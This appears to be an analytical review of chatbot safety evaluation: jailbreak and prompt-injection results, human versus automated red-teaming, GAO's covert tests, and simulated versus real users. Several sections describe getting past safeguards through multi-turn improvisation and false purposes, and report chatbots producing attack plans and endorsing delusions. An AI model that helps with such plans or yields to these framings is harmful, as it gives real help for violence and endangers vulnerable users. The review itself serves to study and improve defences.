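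Judging errors also add up over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 200, a perfect target would appear to survive 100 attempts only 61% of the time. In its May card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it expects scores to vary more when the attacker gets many attempts, because both the model and the judge have to be right every time.

### The results so far

GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on the multi-turn test. OpenAI was still changing the test and described the results as "directional rather than definitive". That caution is fair for a new test, but developers should apply it equally to good results.

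In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI describes these attackers as "quite different" from the ones used in training. This is better evidence of general resistance than GPT-Red's falling success rate against GPT-5.6, because Astra couldn't have learned these attackers' tactics directly. The two sets of attackers may still overlap, since OpenAI developed both. In October, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every attempt budget tested, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

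OpenAI runs these jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround its released models, so an attack that succeeds in the test might not work in ChatGPT.

Astra's improvement on prompt injection looks much larger by some measures than by others. On OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, the average rate of resisting an attack rose by less than four percentage points, from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, that increase would raise the chance of resisting 100 in a row from about 2% to 81%.

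Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, provides a check from outside OpenAI. It used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would work. That chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, which may account for part of its lower rate. An 8.5% chance is still a meaningful risk for an agent with access to someone's email.

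The improvement didn't continue with the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated. If the adjustment makes the models refuse more borderline requests, it will block some attacks, but the models won't necessarily be harder to deceive about what a request is for.

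The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, an outside tester, had found a related weakness before the release. It received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and asked it for help evading biological screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the external classifiers switched off rarely refused, while earlier models had refused more often in the same tests. Versions with full production safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

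The first result is strong evidence of a weakness because it came from a tester outside the company and was unexpected. The later perfect score is weaker evidence that the weakness was fixed, since OpenAI by then knew which kind of request had caused the problem. A new set of requests, written after the fix and withheld from OpenAI, would show whether the model had become more careful about the subject or only about that test.

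## Human attackers compared with automated ones

GPT-Red beat human testers at prompt injection in 2026, but in two earlier studies people found weaknesses that automated attackers had missed. Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so replacing them with simulators saves a developer a lot of money. But if the simulators miss weaknesses that people would find, the developer will learn about those weaknesses only after release.

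### People against six automated attacks

In 2024, researchers mostly tested safety defences with automated attacks that had to succeed in a single message, and several new defences stopped nearly all of them. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used human attackers instead in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models commercially. They tested four defences, all built on Meta's small model Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

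Experienced red-teamers attacked each defence through an ordinary chat window. Each person had 30 minutes per request, could send any number of messages, and did not see colleagues' attempts. If the first person got only part of the answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o agreed that the target had given the harmful answer.

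For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. Two of the six could read the model's internal workings, which the human attackers could not do. The combined score counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Broken by people | Broken by any automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
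| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (reported by its developers) |

The last row is the least reliable. CYGNET is proprietary, so Li and colleagues copied the automated result from its developers' paper, and the human and automated tests may have used different system prompts.

The automated scores were poor predictors of how the defences would fare against people. RR and LAT looked about equally strong against the six automated attacks, but people broke LAT far more often than RR. One of the six, a version of Perez and colleagues' 2022 method, succeeded on only 1.7% of the requests against RR and 3.8% against LAT.

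However, much of the human attackers' lead may have come from being able to hold a conversation, which the automated attacks couldn't do. On HarmBench, 91.62% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. People succeeded on about 71% of the requests on average across the four defences, so they succeeded on only about 6% with a single message. The six automated attacks combined had a higher success rate than that on each of the three defences they were tested against. This doesn't mean that people are worse at single-message attacks, since they had no reason to limit themselves to one message.

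Later work supports this explanation. A similar Llama model failed far more often when Guo and colleagues let a simulator spread a harmful goal over several messages. An automated attacker that could reply to the target might have closed much of the gap in 2024.

Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better. They limited the human red-teamers by time and the programs by computing steps, and the red-teamers varied in skill. People also cost orders of magnitude more. Suppose a human attempt costs $20 and succeeds 60% of the time, while an automated attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 1% of the time. For $20, 200 automated attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. A program often repeats the same mistake, so the real figure would be lower, but a comparison at equal cost could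 easily favour the program.

### A crowd against an adaptive program

The automated attacks of 2024 were also weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed this by attacking 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack suited to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

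One of them was Circuit Breakers, which Li and colleagues had tested under the name RR. The six automated attacks of 2024 together succeeded on 8.3% of the HarmBench requests against it. An automated attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100%. This shows that the low 2024 score reflected weak attackers more than a strong defence. The two set-ups differ, so it doesn't prove that the program was better than the human attackers, who had succeeded on 51.7%.

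Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The task was prompt injection, which didn't require them to persuade a chatbot in conversation. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case. An automated search, in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attacks, succeeded in 69% of cases, and a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

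Success rates usually don't show whether human and automated attackers find the same weaknesses, but these figures do. The participants broke every case, including all those that the automated search broke. Only the participants broke the other 31%, and they did so with limited information about the target and limited feedback from it.

However, a group can achieve a perfect collective score even if nearly every individual attempt fails. If 500 people each have a 1% chance of breaking a given scenario, the chance that at least one of them will is more than 99%. Similarly, a large crowd can produce many successes, such as the competition's 265 against a defence that marks out trusted text and 178 against one that repeats the user's instructions, even if most of its attempts fail.

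Nasr and colleagues say such comparisons are difficult because people vary in skill and testing with many of them is expensive. A competition's result depends on who enters. One exceptional participant could break several scenarios that the other 499 couldn't, and the next competition might not attract anyone as good. Researchers can at least rerun an automated attack with the same settings and budget.

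For a chatbot with millions of users, testing with a crowd of human attackers may still be the right choice, because the developer has to worry about the best attacker among those users, particularly if that person publishes the method. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues recommended that companies keep using human red-teamers and tell them how the defences work, since automated methods couldn't yet reliably expose every weakness. GPT-Red has since outperformed people on another set of prompt injection scenarios, so the advice needs retesting with stronger programs.

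### Four covert tests by the US government

Both studies tested defences in a research setting. In the spring of 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, instead tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the public uses them, without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the four tests. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

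All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Each suggested a method and a location, and three suggested a time. Every test took less than 12 hours. Each chatbot at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common. GAO has not published its prompts or revealed which chatbot gave which answers.

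*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes investigators who used undercover personas with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from public sources, including academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer, and this worked every time.

This is the difference between a static test and a dynamic one in which people write the messages. All four chatbots would have passed a safety test made up of the prewritten prompts. GAO's tests are good evidence that a conversation can succeed where a list of prompts fails. They don't show whether a person does this better than a program, because GAO didn't try a simulator, which can also improvise.

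#### How good the plans were

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts included the commander of a bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that GAO found flaws in the plans, with roads in the wrong place in one case and high walls that would have hidden the targets in another. Brinsa adds that the investigators didn't build a device and couldn't verify every step. GAO considered a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, which is a lower standard than showing that the attack would succeed.

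It is also hard to tell how much the chatbots helped. According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the chatbots combined existing information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. None of the four tests had a person do the same work without a chatbot, so the time saved is an estimate. A stronger design would give two similar groups the same task, one with a chatbot and the other with only a search engine.

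#### What four tests can show

GAO tested each of four chatbots once, on one scenario, and all four attacks succeeded. That is enough to rule out a very low success rate for this kind of attacker. If such attacks worked only 10% of the time, all four would succeed in one of every 10,000 sets of tests. But if they worked half the time, all four would still succeed in about 6% of sets. So even if the four tests were a fair sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 50% to nearly 100%.

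The results can't show which chatbot is safest, because all four failed and no chatbot faced both scenarios. They also can't show how often real users get such help. According to Brinsa, the investigators were professionals with up to 24 working hours for each test, and a less patient person might have given up after the first refusals. Using such testers is acceptable in a worst-case test, because one success is enough to show that the safeguards can fail.

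Responding to GAO's findings, Google said the tests had used earlier models, and all four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify the findings. Checking whether the safeguards have improved would require repeating the tests with new testers and different scenarios.

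The result depends heavily on the scoring method. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. If OpenAI scored the test by message, as it does its mental health conversations, ChatGPT would get 0.991. GAO judged the test by what its investigators had obtained by the end and recorded a failure. Both results can be right, since earlier refusals don't matter to an attacker who eventually gets a useful answer.

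GAO's Kevin Walsh described a similar disagreement in an interview reported by FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). One company reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and pointed out that a third of the replies were benign, a third were refusals and others redirected the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO "got the nefarious information" anyway. The benign replies may also have mattered more than the company's breakdown suggests, because in an attack that proceeds by small steps, a harmless answer can supply part of the plan or make the next request easier. A judge that reads each reply alone cannot detect this.

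### How real attempts look

Professional red-teamers and government investigators may not behave like the people who misuse chatbots. ABC News reports that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to the authorities, and that an AI company disclosed a failed attempt by users in Yemen to build missiles with its model. Known cases like these confirm that some people try to use chatbots for violence, but there are too few to show how attackers typically write.

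*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines a much larger body of evidence. It uses 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including chats by ordinary users and by visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference, to test whether jailbreaks are more complex than normal conversations, as one might expect if breaking a safeguard takes special skill.

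Automated classifiers scored the user's messages and the chatbot's replies for toxicity. The researchers called a conversation a successful jailbreak if both were toxic, an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's messages were, and normal otherwise. They found 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones. They then measured features such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was in a balanced sample of about 104,000 conversations.

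They compared the groups with a statistic called *Cliff's delta*:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is a value drawn at random from one group and Y a value drawn from the other. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to have higher values, and 1 means the first group's values are always higher. Across 36 comparisons the average delta was 0.016, and only three were larger than 0.15 in either direction. The largest was 0.20, for length, which means a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time, ignoring ties.

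Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a natural limit to how complex human jailbreaks get. In the one collection that allowed a comparison over time, users' messages hardly changed even after the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023. If that is right, real attackers aren't in an escalating contest with developers, and a simulator that writes in everyday language may resemble them more than one that produces elaborate tricks.

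But the definition of a jailbreak is too loose to support much of this. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets an insult back counts as a successful attacker. A user who politely extracts a dangerous plan over twenty messages, as GAO's investigators did in fewer than 12 hours, would probably count as normal, because neither side has to write anything that sounds toxic. The attacks that worry developers most could therefore be misclassified as normal conversations.

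The measurements also concern wording more than strategy. A patient attacker may follow a careful plan using short sentences and common words, and those messages would score as simple on most of these measures. The study is good evidence that hostile messages in public chats look much like other messages, but it provides little evidence about how skilled attackers plan a conversation or whether a simulator plans in the same way.

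### Which human advantages researchers have measured

The best-measured advantage of human attackers comes from using a large and varied group. In the 2025 competition, people broke 31% of the selected cases that an adaptive program had missed. Being able to reply to the target is also a well-established advantage, but a simulator that can hold a conversation has it too. There is less evidence for the other advantages that people are said to have.

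*Persistence* is one possible difference between human and automated attackers. In the HarmBench experiment, which limited each attempt to 30 minutes, successful human attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues point out that real attackers can take longer or use more people. Neither they nor GAO tested how much an extra hour adds, however, and persistence doesn't obviously favour people, since a program can run all night, though it may keep repeating one idea.

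There is slightly more evidence on *expertise*. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used a published method to make a model forget hazardous biological knowledge, and red-teamers tried to recover it. The red-teamers had no technical background in biology and struggled to succeed in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours. On 43 questions, human red-teamers did better than the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, but worse than they had against any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suggest that biologists would have done better, but they didn't test any. The suggestion is plausible because a specialist can tell a correct answer from a confidently worded mistake and ask about the missing step.

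GAO's investigators succeeded using false identities, but GAO did not send similar requests without the cover stories, so it is unclear how much the identities helped. Every simulated persona is also a false identity. A human attacker might be able to support one with a long account history or genuine documents, which few simulated tests include, but this possible advantage has not been demonstrated.

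The effect of *shared methods* is even harder to isolate. Li's red-teamers couldn't see one another's attempts, but they all drew on a list of tactics that Scale AI had built over dozens of commercial projects. GAO's investigators also used common techniques. Neither test compared attackers who knew such methods with attackers who didn't.

Li and colleagues published 537 successful human attacks, containing 2,912 prompts, partly to help others build better automated attackers. They first removed the chatbots' answers and the most sensitive material. One of their red-teamers had used another language model to write some of the text for an attack. A tester who wants to know what people add may therefore do better to compare a program working alone with a person using the same program.

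In interviews from 2025, 11 of 15 red-teamers were reluctant to rely on automated tools. Their caution may come from experience of what the tools miss, but it doesn't measure how much they miss, and the tools have improved since.

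## Simulated users compared with real people

Success rates can show whether people or programs break a chatbot more often, but not whether simulated users behave like real ones. This similarity matters when a developer wants to predict how a chatbot will respond to people after release. The *sim-to-real gap* is the measured difference between simulated and real users, or between the results obtained with each. The most direct measurement comes from customer service, where the conversations are harmless and people can play the same part as the simulator.

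### 451 people in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University replaced the simulated customer in τ-Bench, an airline and retail benchmark, with 451 crowdworkers in the United States. The crowdworkers read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played the customer in a chat with the AI agent being tested. The researchers collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks, then had 31 models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

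The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A company that relied on the easiest simulator would expect its agent to fail about 22% of the time, but the agent would fail about 36% of the time with human customers.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The real person types just a name and postcode when the agent asks for them, can't say which order it was, and needs eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gives those details in a complete sentence, says without being asked that it has forgotten the order number, and finishes in three turns. In another task, the agent finds a reservation that doesn't match the customer's trip. The person ends up repeating "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologises and asks the agent to add three bags to that reservation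 anyway.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues measured four dimensions of behaviour:

- *Communication style* (D1) covers the length, politeness and variety of the messages.
- *Information pattern* (D2) covers how much the user reveals and how early.
- *Clarification* (D3) covers uncertainty, questions, and challenges such as "are you sure?"
- *Error reaction* (D4) covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

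Each dimension combines several measures. If a measure has the value M for a simulator and H for people, their similarity is:

Similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

Identical values score 100. GPT-4o compares with people as follows, with the last column calculated from the overall averages:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
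| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, expresses uncertainty less often than people do and includes nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers in each message. When GPT-5 mini simulates a user, it puts 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people on the same tasks.

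The *User-Sim Index* (USI) averages the four dimensions with two other scores, Eval and the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after each conversation. ECE is the average difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) ÷ 6

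DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, the average of its six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 74.3 and 88.1). When the researchers compared one group of participants with another, the index was 92.7. That is the practical maximum, because people also differ from one another.

The largest part of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style, where it scored 45.1 against 87.4 for people. It came close to the human score on error reaction, but the researchers counted certain words and phrases in all of the user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A simulator could therefore match the human score while showing annoyance at the wrong moments.

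The human data is imperfect too. Someone playing a customer has no money at stake and may be more patient than a person who really has lost a flight. The researchers also kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play, which may have removed some of the strangest human behaviour.

All the participants played ordinary customers, so applying the results to attackers or people in distress is an inference. If a simulated attacker reveals its whole purpose in the first message, or politely gives up after a refusal, the target will look safer than it is. Early disclosure would also spoil a test of whether the target can detect hidden suicide risk. But testers instruct attacker models to persist, and SIM-VAIL's simulated patients kept pressing even after safer replies. Those simulators may be too persistent, which would make the target look less safe than it is.

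### Pushback in newer models

Too little pushback may also be a fault of particular models. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested newer simulators on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected points where the chatbot had just challenged or endorsed one of the user's opinions. The simulator wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether this message and the real user's message each pushed back.

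| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did. Luna pushed back equally often whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed with it, because it mostly reacted to factual mistakes. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that the judge considered wrong, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argues that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agrees. The real user repeats the argument, while Luna, writing as the same user, explains why it is wrong.

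A simulated user with a delusion has to keep believing something false while the chatbot agrees, so this habit could ruin the test. Huang gave the simulators no persona. An explicit instruction to hold the belief might help. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown reduced its objections to endorsed errors from 56.6% to 41.3%, still far above the human rate. The Claude results come from only 200 conversations, and no person checked the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

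### The range of real behaviour

A simulator could match the average user and still miss most of the variety among users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) compared 24 simulators with WildChat users who wanted help with coding or writing. The study used 5,000 real conversations for each kind of task and gave every simulator the same goals.

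A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. As a check, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

The researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. If P(c) is the share of real users in group c, Q(c) the share of simulated users, and M(c) the average of the two, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is:

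JS = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c) ÷ M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c) ÷ M(c))

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. For coding, it was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 between real users and the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap was wider for writing, where the divergence was 0.020 between two sets of real users and 0.411 between real users and the closest simulator, UserLM-8B, which had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat.

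A simulator may behave in ways that real users rarely do, which Mehri and colleagues call low precision, or fail to show behaviour that is common among real users, which they call low recall. Low recall is usually worse for a safety test because the chatbot is not tested on how some of its future users will behave. Low precision may waste a tester's time or expose an unlikely failure.

Two simulators that behaved differently came closer to real users when combined than either did alone. Most of the simulators behaved much like one another, so not every pair would give this benefit. For the same reason, agreement among several simulators is limited evidence that a result will hold for people.

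Choosing a more capable model doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was closer to real users than its 70-billion-parameter model, and Zhou and colleagues found a dependable link between general ability and realism only among GPT models. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models repeat 15 human studies on topics such as disclosing personal information. The models' average scores for agreement with the human results ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer and larger models sometimes did worse.

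### Published safety tests and 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) compares four published safety tests to more than 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, led the study. The tests consist of prepared questions and follow-ups, which the researchers sent to Ash and several GPT models 100 times each. Despite the paper's title, the tests don't use simulated users that react to the chatbot.

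Ash gave safe replies about 99.9% of the time on two of the tests. On a third, 0.4% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmful, rising to 10.0% after the user added that the request was for a presentation. On the fourth, a set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash answered 11.3% directly, while three GPT-5 models answered between 54% and 68% directly.

Some direct answers are appropriate, however, because the 30 questions include harmless ones, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate. The GPT models answered all of the least risky questions directly, while Ash did so only 5% of the time. Ash's figure is therefore low partly because it rarely gave direct answers to ordinary questions about suicide.

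Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 real conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model checked each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and flagged 800 of them. Ash's own safety classifier, which shows users a banner with crisis contacts, had caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists read the other 344 or so and found real risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had given crisis contacts in the conversation.

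All three failures concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. The failures make up 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of the flagged ones. The researchers call this a lower bound, because no clinician read the conversations that the language model passed over. They also searched less widely in December, when a conversation needed flags from three of the four readings instead of one. All three failures came from September.

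The failure rates from the tests and from real use can't be compared directly, although Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the rates were far higher in the tests. The tests measured harmful or direct answers, while the audit of real use measured missing crisis contacts. The tests also used the bare model, without the safety classifier that real users had. Most real users never mentioned suicide or self-harm, so a low failure rate across all conversations is weak evidence of how Ash treats those who do.

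The real conversations are more useful for learning about users. One person invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours for the level of danger, and later sent messages containing only the code. The safety classifier missed these messages, but Ash recognised their meaning and gave crisis contacts. A clinician could write a persona that uses a private code, but might not think of it.

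### Conversations with people who came to harm

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, built a test from real chat logs shared by 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm after using chatbots. The team selected 589 passages of up to 20 messages in which the chatbot behaved harmfully or tried to discourage harm.

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, is a static test. At each user message in a passage, the target chatbot receives the real conversation up to that point and writes a reply. A judge scores the reply for one of 16 behaviours. The software then discards the reply and returns to the original transcript for the next test item.

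The table shows how often several models agreed with a delusion, and how often they discouraged self-harm in the passages that called for it:

| Source of the reply | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

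GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions far less often when the researchers ran it again. This is partly because they had picked passages where the original chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply tends to be better. The original users may also have had memory features or other settings that the test lacks. If so, the test understates the danger in the real product. The self-harm figures come from only six people.

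Moore and colleagues didn't run simulated users through the same test, so nobody knows how much the realism changed the results. All five earlier delusion tests they list for comparison used simulated conversations. Rankings offer one way to compare. *SimAI* (2026) used 42 simulated vulnerable users and gave Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-4o the highest. In *DelusionEval*, closely related models rank in the same order for endorsing delusions. In SIM-VAIL, Grok also gave simulated patients some of the worst replies.

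The two kinds of test give less consistent results on whether newer models do better. SIM-VAIL found newer models generally safer, while Moore and colleagues found no steady improvement within model families. GPT-4o, for instance, did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The tests cover different models and behaviours, so the results may not actually conflict.

*DelusionEval* also adds to the evidence on conversation length. When GPT-5.4 received 350 more messages of the real history before a passage, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This comparison isn't quite like for like, because only passages late in a long conversation had 350 earlier messages to add. But longer histories still brought more delusional replies in a separate analysis that controlled for how often the earlier chatbot had behaved badly.

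*DelusionEval* uses fixed transcripts, so it can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the user. Simulated users react to each reply, but perhaps not as a real person would. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina and colleagues based 30 simulated users on 40 documented cases and had a clinically trained colleague review them, but the researchers acknowledge that simulated users can't reproduce the full course of real distress.

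### Training a simulator to pass for a person

In two studies, changing a simulator's prompt was not enough to make it behave like a real person. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the simulator expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, a classifier could still tell simulated from real sessions after every change to the prompt. Changing the model's weights, the internal values that training adjusts, worked better.

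In December 2025, another team led by Slingshot AI described a way to do this. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, trained a simulator to deceive a *discriminator*, a second model that tries to tell real users from simulated ones. It works like this:

1. The simulator, based on Llama 3.3 70B, first learns to predict real users' messages from 160,000 sessions with Ash.
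2. It then holds new conversations with a chatbot. For each one it receives a real user's profile, summaries of their past sessions, and a summary of the session it is to imitate.
3. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and simulated sessions. After each user message, it estimates the probability p that the user is real.
4. Each simulated message earns a reward for how far it moves that estimate.
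5. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The software pairs the most convincing with the least convincing.
6. Further training makes the simulator more likely to write the better message in each pair. A new discriminator then trains on the improved simulator, and the cycle repeats.

The reward for the message at turn t is:

rₜ = ln(pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)) − ln(pₜ₋₁ ÷ (1 − pₜ₋₁))

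A message that lowers the discriminator's estimate from 50% to 20% gets a reward of −1.39, and one that raises it from 50% to 60% gets 0.41. The discriminator reads the whole conversation so far, because a phrase that looks natural once may look artificial the fourth time.

The untrained simulators were too agreeable. They committed to a healthy change, or something similar, in about 40% of their messages, compared with about 15% for real users. They also exposed fewer of the chatbot's faults. A judge found problems in 3.02% of the chatbot's messages to real users, 0.98% to 2.54% of its messages to untrained simulators, and 3.07% to 3.31% of its messages to trained simulators.

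Zhu and colleagues then compared simulated and real failure rates across 14 versions of the chatbot. The correlation was 0.63 for untrained Llama and fell to 0.53 after the model was trained on real sessions alone. One round of training against the discriminator raised it to 0.69 and a second raised it to 0.82, but a third lowered it to 0.78. The simulator could therefore predict fairly well which versions would cause more problems for real users.

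The correlation of 0.82 is based on only 14 versions, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.94. It is also the best result of three rounds. The same judge scored the real and simulated conversations, so its biases could make the two look more alike than they are.

The researchers also checked whether a simulator could predict the result of an A/B test of three models that Slingshot AI had tried to improve. The simulator, which had not yet been trained against a discriminator, predicted that all three changes would make the models worse. In real use, the failure rate rose clearly for one model and slightly for another, but fell from 1.54% to 1.42% for the third. Zhu and colleagues call the predicted and actual directions consistent. That isn't true of the third model, although a fall that small could be due to chance.

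This method needs thousands of real conversations with the chatbot or one like it. It suits a company testing an update, but a developer can't use it before a first release. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

Other researchers have since trained simulators on public data. In October 2026, Gul, Laban and colleagues released UserLM-2.0 in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They trained it with rewards for both fooling a discriminator and pursuing its assigned goal. When the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator learned to beat it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps.

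UserLM-2.0 completed its task and passed as human in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The test is fairly lenient, because the simulator passed if just one of three discriminators classified it as human. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the discriminator and rewards the simulator for messages that the discriminator can't distinguish from those of a particular real user.

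### Why a realistic simulator can miss dangerous users

A discriminator classifies one conversation at a time as real or simulated. Suppose one real user in 10,000 describes a plan to end their life. A simulator that never produces such a conversation could still pass as real every time, because each of its conversations would resemble those of the other 9,999 users.

Measures of variety barely change when a simulator leaves out a rare kind of user. If it never produces a kind of user who makes up 0.01% of the real population, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and real users rises by only about 0.00005, far less than the 0.028 measured between two groups of real users for coding.

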